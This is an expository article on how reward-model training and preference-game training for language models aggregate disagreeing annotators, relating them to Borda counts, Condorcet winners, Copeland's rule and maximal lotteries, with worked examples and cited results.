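# Condorcet-consistent and Borda-like aggregation in language model preference training

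## What annotators' disagreements look like as data

In preference training, developers teach a language model what kind of answer people like. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers then adjust the model to make responses of the preferred kind more likely. Annotators often disagree. If 60% of them favour one answer to a prompt and 40% favour another, how often should the trained model give the second answer?

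If 40% of annotators prefer a response, it is defensible for a model to give that response 40% of the time, or never. Developers rarely choose between these options on purpose, but any procedure that trains a single model on conflicting judgements has to settle the conflicts somehow. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, has long had names for the ways of doing this. The two that matter for language models go back to an argument between the founders of voting theory, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* dates to the 18th century. Their methods can elect different candidates, because Borda wanted the candidate with the highest average position on the ballots and Condorcet wanted the one who beats each rival in a head-to-head vote.

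### How much annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose makers had published only combined labels. Four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none.

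The authors then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes. Factual errors and garbled output contributed to 14% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Length contributed to 38% and 44% respectively, and an ambiguous prompt to about a fifth of both. The samples were small, and the authors agreed only moderately when they labelled the causes independently (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, careless work is unlikely to explain most of the disagreements, which seem to come from people wanting different things from an answer.

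Annotators also disagree about which values a response should express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses, which varied in whether they leaned secular or traditional and whether they stressed personal autonomy or security. Every country had substantial groups on each side, so sorting annotators by nationality would not remove the disagreement.

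### From rankings to a preference matrix

Suppose each annotator can rank all the candidate responses to a prompt from best to worst. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call the collection of rankings, with the share of annotators who hold each one, a profile. Full rankings are expensive to collect, so developers mostly gather pairwise comparisons, whose results on average are determined by the profile. For two responses y and y′, P(y ≻ y′) is the share of annotators who rank y above y′. The preference matrix lists these shares for every pair of responses to one prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret each entry as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. The two entries for a pair add up to 1, and their difference, P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y), is the margin.

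Suppose three of five annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses this profile for favourite colours, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. Three of the five annotators place A above B, so P(A ≻ B) = 3/5 = 0.6. The same three place A above C, so P(A ≻ C) is also 0.6. All five place B above C, so P(B ≻ C) = 1.

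| Share who prefer the row to the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – |

A Condorcet winner is a response that more than half of annotators prefer to each rival in a pairwise comparison. A is one, because 60% of annotators prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. A also has an outright majority, meaning that more than half of annotators rank it first. This is a stronger condition: anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival, so a response with an outright majority is always a Condorcet winner. B is a minority-preferred response, meaning that some annotators, but fewer than half, rank it first. Nobody ranks C first.

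Borda's method gives a different result. With three responses, each annotator gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2. B wins, even though three of the five annotators rank A first and A therefore beats B head to head. This happens because A's supporters rank B second, while B's supporters rank A last.

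One can get the same totals without seeing a single ranking. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, points out that a response's Borda points equal the number of pairwise contests it wins, added up over all the annotators. Dividing by the number of annotators and the number of rivals turns the total into an average of matrix entries:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

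The average is more useful for language models because it still makes sense when there are too many possible responses to list. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a response's Borda score as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a rival drawn from the comparison distribution, which supplies the responses annotators see. The figures above are for the case where both rivals are equally likely to be drawn.

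### Majorities that run in a circle

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. In the standard example, one annotator ranks three responses A > B > C, another ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every response loses to another by a two-thirds majority. This is the Condorcet paradox, and the loop of majorities is called a Condorcet cycle. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their rankings are combined. Borda scores don't pick a winner here either, because all three responses get 3 points.

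In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) give the same three rankings arbitrary population shares α₁, α₂ and α₃. The matrix then has P(A ≻ B) = 1 − α₂, P(B ≻ C) = 1 − α₃ and P(C ≻ A) = 1 − α₁, and all three are above one half exactly when every share is below one half. The five-annotator example belongs to this family, with shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. When more than half of the annotators hold the first ranking, a majority no longer prefers C to A, and A becomes the Condorcet winner.

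Every response in a preference cycle is minority-preferred, because no ranking is shared by half of the annotators. A rule that excluded minority-preferred responses would therefore leave no response for the model to produce.

A response that only a minority of annotators rank first can still be the Condorcet winner, because it can win a majority against each alternative in pairwise comparisons. Suppose two annotators rank A, B, C, two rank C, B, A, and one ranks B, A, C. Only one of the five puts B first, but B beats A by three to two with the votes of those who like C best, and beats C by three to two with the votes of those who like A best.

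With three or more responses, the preference matrix does not determine how many annotators rank each one first. Imagine one population in which half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, and another in which half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. Every entry of both matrices is 0.5, but B is the first choice of nobody in the first population and of half the annotators in the second. Kim and colleagues conclude that no training method that uses only pairwise shares can always give each response a probability equal to the share of annotators who rank it first. With only two responses this is possible, because P(A ≻ B) is the share who rank A first.

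### Two ways of training on comparisons

The usual method is reward-model training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response y a single score r(y). The Bradley–Terry model relates the scores to the comparisons by the formula P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that about 73% prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers fit the scores to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it was before preference training. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Direct preference optimization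 (DPO) has the same target but does not use a separate reward model. Because the scores place all responses on a single scale, they cannot reproduce a Condorcet cycle. Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores reproduce the order of the Borda scores.

Preference-game training is the method that Munos and colleagues proposed under the name Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). There is no score for a single response. Developers fit a model that takes in two responses and predicts P(y ≻ y′) directly, so a cycle in the data can survive as a cycle in the model. They then set up a game between two policies, a policy being the probability distribution over responses that a language model gives for a prompt. Each policy draws a response, and its payoff is the probability that an annotator prefers that response to the opponent's. The training looks for the policy π that does best against its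 most dangerous opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

A policy that solves this forms a Nash equilibrium when it plays against a copy of itself, meaning neither side can gain by changing alone. Developers normally add the KL penalty here too. Without it, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, the voting theorists' term for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) restates that the reward model corresponds to Borda and the game to maximal lotteries.

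The two methods agree on the 60/40 question. Kim and colleagues consider two nearly tied responses, with shares of ½ + ε and ½ − ε, and remove the penalty. Both methods then give the first response every time, however small ε is, and the second every time if ε is slightly negative. So when there are only two answers, neither method ever gives the one that a 40% minority prefers. The methods can disagree only when there are at least three responses, as they do over A and B in the five-annotator example.

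### A policy as a lottery

Most voting rules return one winner, but a language model samples its responses, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and training sets the probability of each. The matching concept in social choice theory is a probabilistic social choice function, which takes the voters' rankings and returns a lottery, or probability distribution, over the alternatives. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explicitly treat the possible responses to a prompt as the alternatives, the annotators as the voters, and the policy as the lottery, so choosing a training method amounts to choosing a probabilistic voting rule.

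Whether a lottery is desirable is a separate question. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest treating whole distributions over responses as the options people choose between. They consider this fairer because any fixed answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations that matter to one side, and a model that always gives that answer leaves them out for everybody. Pásztor and colleagues see a drawback in the randomness when users need consistent and reliable answers. Both points seem right, but for different prompts, since a question about the best way to mourn a parent calls for more variety than one about a drug dose.

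The choice of rule can determine which alternative wins on the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters over three alternatives in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Borda's count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, elects B.

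### Where the comparison with voting is loose

In a textbook election, every voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe how language models differ. The number of possible responses is unlimited, each annotator sees only a few of them, only a few annotators see each response, and the annotators may not resemble the people who will use the model. Developers also need a function that can score responses nobody has compared yet. Dai and Fleisig divide the task into generalising from the observed comparisons and combining people's conflicting preferences. The voting analogy applies to the second part, but they find that RLHF research had dealt almost entirely with the first.

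The data are extremely sparse. According to a comparison of datasets by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, only one annotator judged each prompt in Anthropic's HH dataset and in PRISM, which was built from 1,500 annotators' conversations with language models. The median PRISM annotator made 19 comparisons. In their own dataset, Community Alignment, the median is 67, and 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each. For most prompts, nobody has observed anything like a preference matrix, and an entry of 0.6 is a model's estimate from single votes by different people on similar prompts. Where several annotators did judge the same pair, Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take the majority label before training, which turns a 0.6 into a 1.

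Collecting only one label per comparison can even change which aggregation rule reward-model training follows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that training does pick the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so a response that wins all its pairs has the highest possible average and is both the Borda and the Condorcet winner. But it is the winner only on the recorded labels, and a different sample of annotators might have given different ones.

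It is also doubtful that each annotator has a fixed ranking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where the same person had scored closely similar prompts and responses. The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of these cases. Some of the gaps may reflect real differences between the texts, but a good part of the apparent disagreement between annotators probably comes from individuals scoring inconsistently.

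To avoid the problem of sparse data, Halpern and colleagues study an idealised case in which developers know the true share of annotators who prefer one response to the other in every pair of candidates, and can give each response any score. The only remaining question is how the training objective combines the annotators' preferences.

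## How a scalar reward model ranks responses by Borda score

In the idealised case of Halpern and colleagues, each response to a prompt can have any score r(y), and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) of annotators prefer y to z. Developers choose the scores that minimise the loss

L(r) = − Σ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The logarithm penalises surprise. If the model gave a 90% chance to the choice an annotator made, that label adds about 0.11 to the loss, and if the model gave it 10%, the label adds 2.30. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so one score can be fixed at 0 without affecting anything.

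### The theorem and its proof

Take two responses y and z and raise r(y) slightly. The loss has one term for the annotators who prefer y and another for those who prefer z. Differentiating the two together with respect to r(y) gives

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z),

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must sum to zero over all of y's rivals. Dividing by the number of rivals gives

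average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z).

The left-hand side is the model's predicted average win rate for y, and the right-hand side is y's Borda score when every rival is equally likely to be drawn. So the fit has to match each response's average win rate, but it can be wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors cancel.

Counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie adds half a point to both sides for every response. The left-hand side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average predicted win rate of a response with score t against the whole set. The function f is the same for all responses and rises with t, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof for any comparison distribution, with the averages weighted accordingly.

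The argument holds even if annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. It requires only the idealised conditions of unlimited data and a free score for every response, and a loss that has a minimum. If one response wins all its comparisons, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score minimises it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, avoid this by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalty adds a term proportional to r(y) to the left-hand side, which still rises with r(y), so the order is the same.

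Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 as part of a method for rating chess players, as Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) recount in *Fraction-like Ratings from Preferential Voting*. Halpern and colleagues trace it from Zermelo through several researchers who rediscovered it, including Bradley and Terry in 1952, and who all assumed that results really followed the model. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the closest earlier statement of the theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues then brought the theorem to RLHF.

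### The five annotators again

In the earlier example, three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. With C's score fixed at 0, the two remaining conditions are

σ(a − b) + σ(a) = 1.2 and σ(b − a) + σ(b) = 1.4,

where a and b are the scores of A and B. The solution is a ≈ 1.24 and b ≈ 1.55.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
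|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A against C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B against C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A's two predicted shares average 0.6, the same as its two actual shares. But the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It understates A's support against B and overstates A's support against C by the same amount.

The second stage of training passes this error on to the language model. Without a KL penalty, the model maximises its expected score, Σ π(y) r(y). This is a weighted average of the three scores, so it reaches its maximum of 1.55 only if the policy gives B all the probability, however small B's lead. The model then never produces A, which three of the five annotators rank first. A KL penalty of finite strength would leave A and C some probability.

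In an example from Camps and colleagues, eighteen committee members rank four items, and ten of them put item a first. Zermelo's method gives item b a strength of 0.387 and a only 0.303. An item's strength is e raised to its fitted score, rescaled so that the strengths add up to 1. The members who put a first all rank b second, and most of the others rank a last or next to last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the three annotators who like A best falsely say that they prefer C to B. A keeps its 6 points, B falls from 7 to 4, and C rises from 2 to 5, so A now wins instead of B.

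A Borda winner is never a Condorcet loser, which is a response that loses to every rival by majority. For each pair, P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) add up to 1, so the average of all the Borda scores is ½. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* states the same fact in terms of margins, where the average score is always 0. The winner must score at least the average, ½. A Condorcet loser gets less than ½ against each rival, so its Borda score is below ½ and it can't be the winner.

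The same reasoning shows that a Condorcet winner always scores above ½. Reward-model training can rank such a response second or lower, as it does with A above, but never below the average. By contrast, choosing the response with the most first places can select one that loses to every other response. For example, if four annotators rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A and two rank C, B, A, then A has the most first places but loses to both B and C by five to four.

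### Annotator identity as hidden context

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response, but not the identity of the annotator who compared the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean information that affects the labels but isn't an input to the model. Let u(y, h) be the value of response y to annotator h. The data contain only the share of annotators for whom u(y, h) is greater than u(z, h), and the fitted score r(y) can't depend on h. Training therefore has to combine the annotators' preferences, and by the theorem it does so by Borda score.

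The definition of hidden context covers more than differences between people. If some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the instruction each followed is hidden context. So is a lapse of attention that affected a label. A model can't distinguish settled disagreement from noise using the labels alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores follow the average value of each response across annotators if individual deviations from that average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This assumption suits random mistakes better than disagreements over values, where some responses divide people far more than others. In general, the Borda score averages a response's percentile in each annotator's own ordering rather than its value.

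Their synthetic test shows how much Borda scores can differ from average values. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option *a* below 0.8 is worth *a*. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes it worth either 2*a* or nothing. Every option *a* therefore has an average value of *a*, so ranking by average value would put 1 at the top. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than the averages.

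The Borda score is a + 0.1 for options with a below 0.8 and a/2 + 0.05 for the rest. It rises almost to 0.9 as a approaches 0.8, drops by half there, and recovers only to 0.55 at a = 1. An option worth 0.5 to everyone therefore ranks above one worth 1 on average. The risky options lose to all the safe ones half the time, and the size of their margin when they win does not affect their score.

To detect hidden context in real data, the same researchers trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and a categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. They then calculated r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. They attribute the remaining variation, which is within each response's distribution, to hidden context.

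They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They also tested ordinary single-score reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the ordinary model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

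| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the mixed data. The absolute values depend heavily on the version, so an r² of 0.53 means little except in comparison with the others in its column. The jailbreak rates show the practical harm of using one score for two standards, since the mixed model scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the prompts. This doesn't show that Borda's rule in particular was responsible, because any single score would have had to trade off the two standards. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the categorical model's score distribution lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on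 helpfulness.

### When the Borda and Condorcet winners coincide

If the Bradley–Terry model holds for the population, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner are the same response. There are then scores r for which σ(r(y) − r(z)) equals P(y ≻ z) for every pair of responses, and fitting the reward model recovers them. The response with the highest score beats every other response by majority and also has the highest average win probability.

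This condition is demanding because, under the model, odds multiply along a chain. If 60% prefer A to B (odds of 3 to 2) and 80% prefer B to C (odds of 4 to 1), the odds for A over C must be 6 to 1, or about 86%. The five annotators' preferences violate the condition without forming a cycle. All five prefer B to C and a majority prefers A to B, so under the model everyone would have to prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

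Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that when exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses, reward-model training finds the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, if there is one. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and even a single annotator's choices may form a cycle. If the labels form a complete ranking, training recovers all of it.

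Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing the standard tests of majority rule. They argue that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison because a second would double the cost. They also note that OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time for its early RLHF models, which gives enough pairs for the choice of voting rule to matter.

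The explanation is weaker than it looks, because the recorded winner may not be the population's. Suppose developers draw a new annotator at random for each of the three pairs in the five-annotator example. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B always beats C and beats A 40% of the time, so B is the recorded Condorcet winner more often than A. In the remaining 24% of draws, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the recorded winner is that person's favourite.

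The analysis also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model learns from many prompts. If a thousand prompts involve the same 60/40 disagreement and have one label each, those labels probably average close to 0.6. The model is then fitting split shares again, which restores the Borda ordering.

The condition doesn't guarantee everything a voting theorist would want. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which three labels form a cycle, with y1 preferred to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1. The only recorded vote between y1 and y2 favours y1, so it is unanimous, but the fitted model gives the two responses equal scores.

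### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

When developers have several labels for each comparison, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the shares with majority verdicts before fitting. The new loss is

− Σ 1[P(y ≻ z) > ½] log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the bracket equals 1 if a majority prefers y to z and 0 otherwise. The earlier proof applies with one substitution. Assuming an odd number of annotators, so that no pair is tied, each response's average predicted win rate must now equal the fraction of its rivals that it beats by majority. The scores therefore rank responses by their number of majority wins, which is Copeland's rule. A Condorcet winner beats all its rivals and nothing else does, so it always comes first.

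In the five-annotator example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A now ranks first instead of B. The small penalty on large scores is necessary when fitting these labels, because A wins every comparison and its score would otherwise grow without limit.

Many developers clean their data by taking the majority label, which changes the voting rule whether or not they intend it to. The change is only partial when panels are small. If three randomly drawn annotators vote on each pair in the example, A is the recorded Condorcet winner 42% of the time and B 35%, compared with 36% and 40% when each pair has a single label.

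Copeland's rule also ignores the size of each majority, so 51% counts as much as 99%, and ties are common. In the earlier 23-voter cycle, each of the three alternatives beats one and loses to the other, so Copeland's rule ranks them equally, while Borda's picks C. *Differential Voting* (2026) instead changes the loss function. It uses "soft" versions of Copeland's rule and of Kemeny's, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. These versions approach the classical rules in the limit and also rank a Condorcet winner first when one exists.

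### When responses have to share parameters

So far every response has had its own score, independent of the others. Real reward models instead calculate scores from features of the text, using parameters that all responses share, because they have to score responses that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training chooses only the weights. This corresponds to keeping a pretrained language model's internal representation of a response fixed and training one final layer on top of it.

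With free scores, reward-model training always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to it. So y does at least as well as z against every other response and also beats z, which gives it a higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails for linear rewards. For a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, they constructed a population that unanimously prefers one response to another while the best-fitting reward ranks them in the opposite order. The same construction shows that the learned ranking can differ from the majority ranking even when the majority preferences have no cycles and some choice of weights would reproduce their ranking exactly.

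Their example has six responses, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that four are enough. In a version with four, suppose the only features are length and clarity, both measured relative to a response F. Response D scores 2 on length and 1 on clarity, E scores 1 on both, and F scores 0 on both. Sixty per cent of annotators like length and give clarity twice the weight, so they rank the three responses D, E, F. The other 40% care only about brevity and rank them F, E, D.

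We then add F′, which is slightly shorter than F and clearer by the same amount. The first group prefers F′ to F for its clarity and the second for its brevity, so the choice is unanimous. But as F′ approaches F, the fitted weights approach roughly 0.20 for length and 0.10 for clarity. F′ loses more reward for being shorter than it gains for being clearer, so the reward model ranks it below F.

The first-order condition explains how this can happen. With free scores, there is one equation for each response, and together they make every response's predicted average win rate match the observed one. With linear rewards, there is one equation for each feature, so this example has two equations for four responses, too few to make every average match. The large differences between D, E and F, which are mainly in length, account for most of the loss. F′ and F have nearly identical features, so ranking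 them incorrectly adds almost nothing to the loss.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the original proof contains a wrong parameter value, but that the theorem still holds once it is corrected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated a repaired version of the six-response construction with up to 2,000 comparisons per pair. With that many, the linear Bradley–Terry fit violated both unanimity and the majority ranking in all thirty runs, so collecting more labels doesn't fix the problem. But the unanimous pair was at the bottom of the majority ranking. A rule that Ge and colleagues designed to respect unanimity corrected the order, but its top response did not improve the outcome for the worse-off group. Since training pushes the language model towards the top of the ranking, a mistake at the bottom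 may do little harm.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that more flexible rewards can also violate unanimity, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. The polynomial counterexample has 8 responses for degree two and 112 for degree ten, though this many may not be needed. The paper also shows that, under certain conditions, spreading comparisons evenly restores unanimity for linear rewards, but not agreement with the majority ranking.

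Training on majority labels doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues show that fitting a linear reward to majority verdicts recovers the majority ranking whenever some choice of weights can produce it. But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote sometimes violates unanimity. The stronger guarantees of Xiao and colleagues depend on being able to give each response any score. Ge and colleagues designed a linear rule that recovers the majority ranking under the same condition and never violates unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top in Copeland's order, skipping any response that the features or a unanimous preference rule out for that position. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features, which guarantees that some acceptable ranking exists.

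Without that assumption, there may be no acceptable linear ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order of that feature, but it can't put the middle one first, even if every annotator does. To address this, they let each response's score deviate slightly from the weighted sum and look for the smallest deviations that satisfy unanimity and the majority preferences. The deviations exist only for responses in the data, so developers have to score new responses with the linear part alone. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the linear part from their method had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

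## How the preference game produces a maximal lottery

Preference-game training replaces the scores of the last section with a contest between two policies, π and π′. The payoff to π is an average of the entries in the preference matrix, weighted by how often each pair of responses comes up:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(z) P(y ≻ z),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses y and z. Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, compares the max–min goal to competing on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. A developer with this goal would want the best possible result against whichever competitor does best against its own model. That competitor need not be at the top of the overall ranking, because majorities can run in a circle.

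### Why the value of the game is one half

For two different responses y and z, P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) add up to 1. A response compared with itself counts as a tie, worth ½ to each side. So for any two policies, P(π ≻ π′) + P(π′ ≻ π) = 1, and a policy that plays against itself gets ½.

No player can guarantee more than ½, because the opponent can copy their policy. Likewise, no opponent can hold every policy below ½, because the first player can copy the opponent's policy. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the most that one player can guarantee equals the lowest score to which the other can limit them. Both values must therefore be ½, so some policy gets at least ½ against every opponent.

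This policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a lottery whose average margin against every opponent is at least zero. The margin of y over z is 2P(y ≻ z) − 1, so an average margin of at least zero is the same as a payoff of at least ½. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with introducing the idea in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn with developing its theory in the 1980s. Other researchers later rediscovered it under names such as "the game theory method" and "the von Neumann winner".

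Munos and colleagues did not mention maximal lotteries in their 2023 paper. Heymann credits Wang and colleagues with making the connection that same year, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues later gave a full proof for language models. If the list of responses is short and the matrix is known, the maximal lottery can be found by linear programming. For open-ended text, developers have to approximate it by training.

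### Ties and identical responses

The proof depends on how developers count ties. Maura-Rivero and colleagues allow annotators to like two responses equally, and count half of these indifferent annotators toward each response. The payoff of y against z is then P(y ≻ z) + ½P(y ∼ z). If 40% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and 40% are indifferent, A's payoff against B is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The half points matter most when both policies produce the same response. Suppose 60% prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, but identical responses earn nothing. An opponent could then lower a policy's score by copying the response it gives most often. The policy's best strategy would be to produce A 40% of the time and B, the less popular response, 60% of the time. With half a point for identical responses, the best strategy is to always produce A.

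Developers often make annotators choose even when they have no preference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this does no harm if indifferent annotators choose at random, because the recorded shares then already include the half points. But indifferent annotators may tend to pick whichever response they see first. If all of them did this in the example with 40% indifferent, and B always came first, only 40% of the recorded choices would favour A, and B would win the game. Showing the two responses in random order avoids the problem.

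### A Condorcet winner gets all the probability

Suppose that a response c beats every rival by majority. A policy that always produces c scores at least ½ on average against any policy, so it is an equilibrium policy. It is also the only one. If a policy π sometimes produces a rival, then always producing c ties with π when π produces c and has a better than even chance of winning when π produces a rival. Its average score against π is therefore above ½, so π can't be an equilibrium policy.

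In the five-annotator example, A is the Condorcet winner. A policy that always produced A would beat one that produced A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, winning 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 51% of the comparisons. The game's solution is therefore a policy that always produces A, whereas reward-model training leads to one that always produces B.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour and generated 2,048 comparisons from the five annotators' rankings, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. The copy they trained with a reward model almost always answered red, and the copy trained on the game almost always answered blue. When they removed green from the options, both copies answered blue.

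Another experiment used a Condorcet cycle in which a third of the population held each ranking. The game produced each colour about a third of the time, while reward-model training settled on green, apparently by chance. The conditions favoured the game, because the researchers calculated the preference shares directly from the data instead of training a model to predict them, and they forced a tenth of each training batch to be an even sample of the three colours. The experiment confirms the theory for three possible answers but doesn't test it on open-ended text.

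### When the policy has to mix responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved a converse: if no two responses are exactly tied, an equilibrium policy that always gives the same response must give the Condorcet winner. An equilibrium policy scores at least ½ against every rival, so if it always gives y, then y must at least tie with every other response. Since there are no ties, y beats them all.

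The policy mixes only if no response beats all the others, so a cycle among some of the responses is not enough. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51% to 54%, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53%, so the equilibrium policy always produces the fourth.

When the policy mixes responses, it uses at least three. If it used only y and z, and a majority preferred y, an opponent that always produced y would tie when the policy produced y and win when it produced z.

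Exact ties can leave several equilibria. In the earlier populations where annotators split evenly on every pair of responses, every policy is an equilibrium, so the annotators' preferences can't determine which one training reaches. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) studied small games with many equilibria, using algorithms that pull the policy towards a reference policy. The choice of reference determined which equilibrium training reached, and a uniform reference led to the most evenly spread one. A language model trained on evenly split preferences would thus behave mostly like its reference model. Halpern and colleagues note that such cases are exceptional and that a typical matrix has only one maximal lottery.

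### The top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set by majority. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only response in the top cycle. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, an equilibrium policy never produces a response outside the top cycle.

To see why, suppose a policy produces responses outside the top cycle with probability ε. Removing those responses and scaling up the remaining probabilities gives a new policy. When the old policy produces a response from the top cycle, the new one ties with it on average, because both then draw from the same distribution. When the old policy produces an outside response, the new one wins on average. The new policy therefore beats the old one, so the old one can't have been an equilibrium policy. A policy that produces nothing from the top cycle can't be one either,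 because any member of the top cycle would beat it.

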